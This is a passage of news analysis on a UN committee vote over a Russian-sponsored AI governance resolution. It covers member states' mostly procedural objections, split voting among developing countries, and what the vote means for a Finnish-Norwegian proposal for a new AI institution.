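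Few of the reported objections were about the danger of AI. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process's substantive discussions. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft two months after asking UN members to explore a new institution, which shows that supporters of controlling frontier AI don't necessarily support every resolution on governing it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative, said the supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain countries and corporations.

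The developing countries did not vote as a bloc. Russia and its co-sponsor Belarus are not members of the G77, so at most 77 of the group's 134 members voted in favour. Mexico supported the text but asked others to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. Its progress shows that a resolution on AI can advance over American and European objections, so Finland and Norway could in principle win a vote on a study of their institution. They would need far more support than their call attracted in September, mostly from developing countries. In return, Finland and Norway could offer to pay for delegates to attend, an idea Zambia has already raised.
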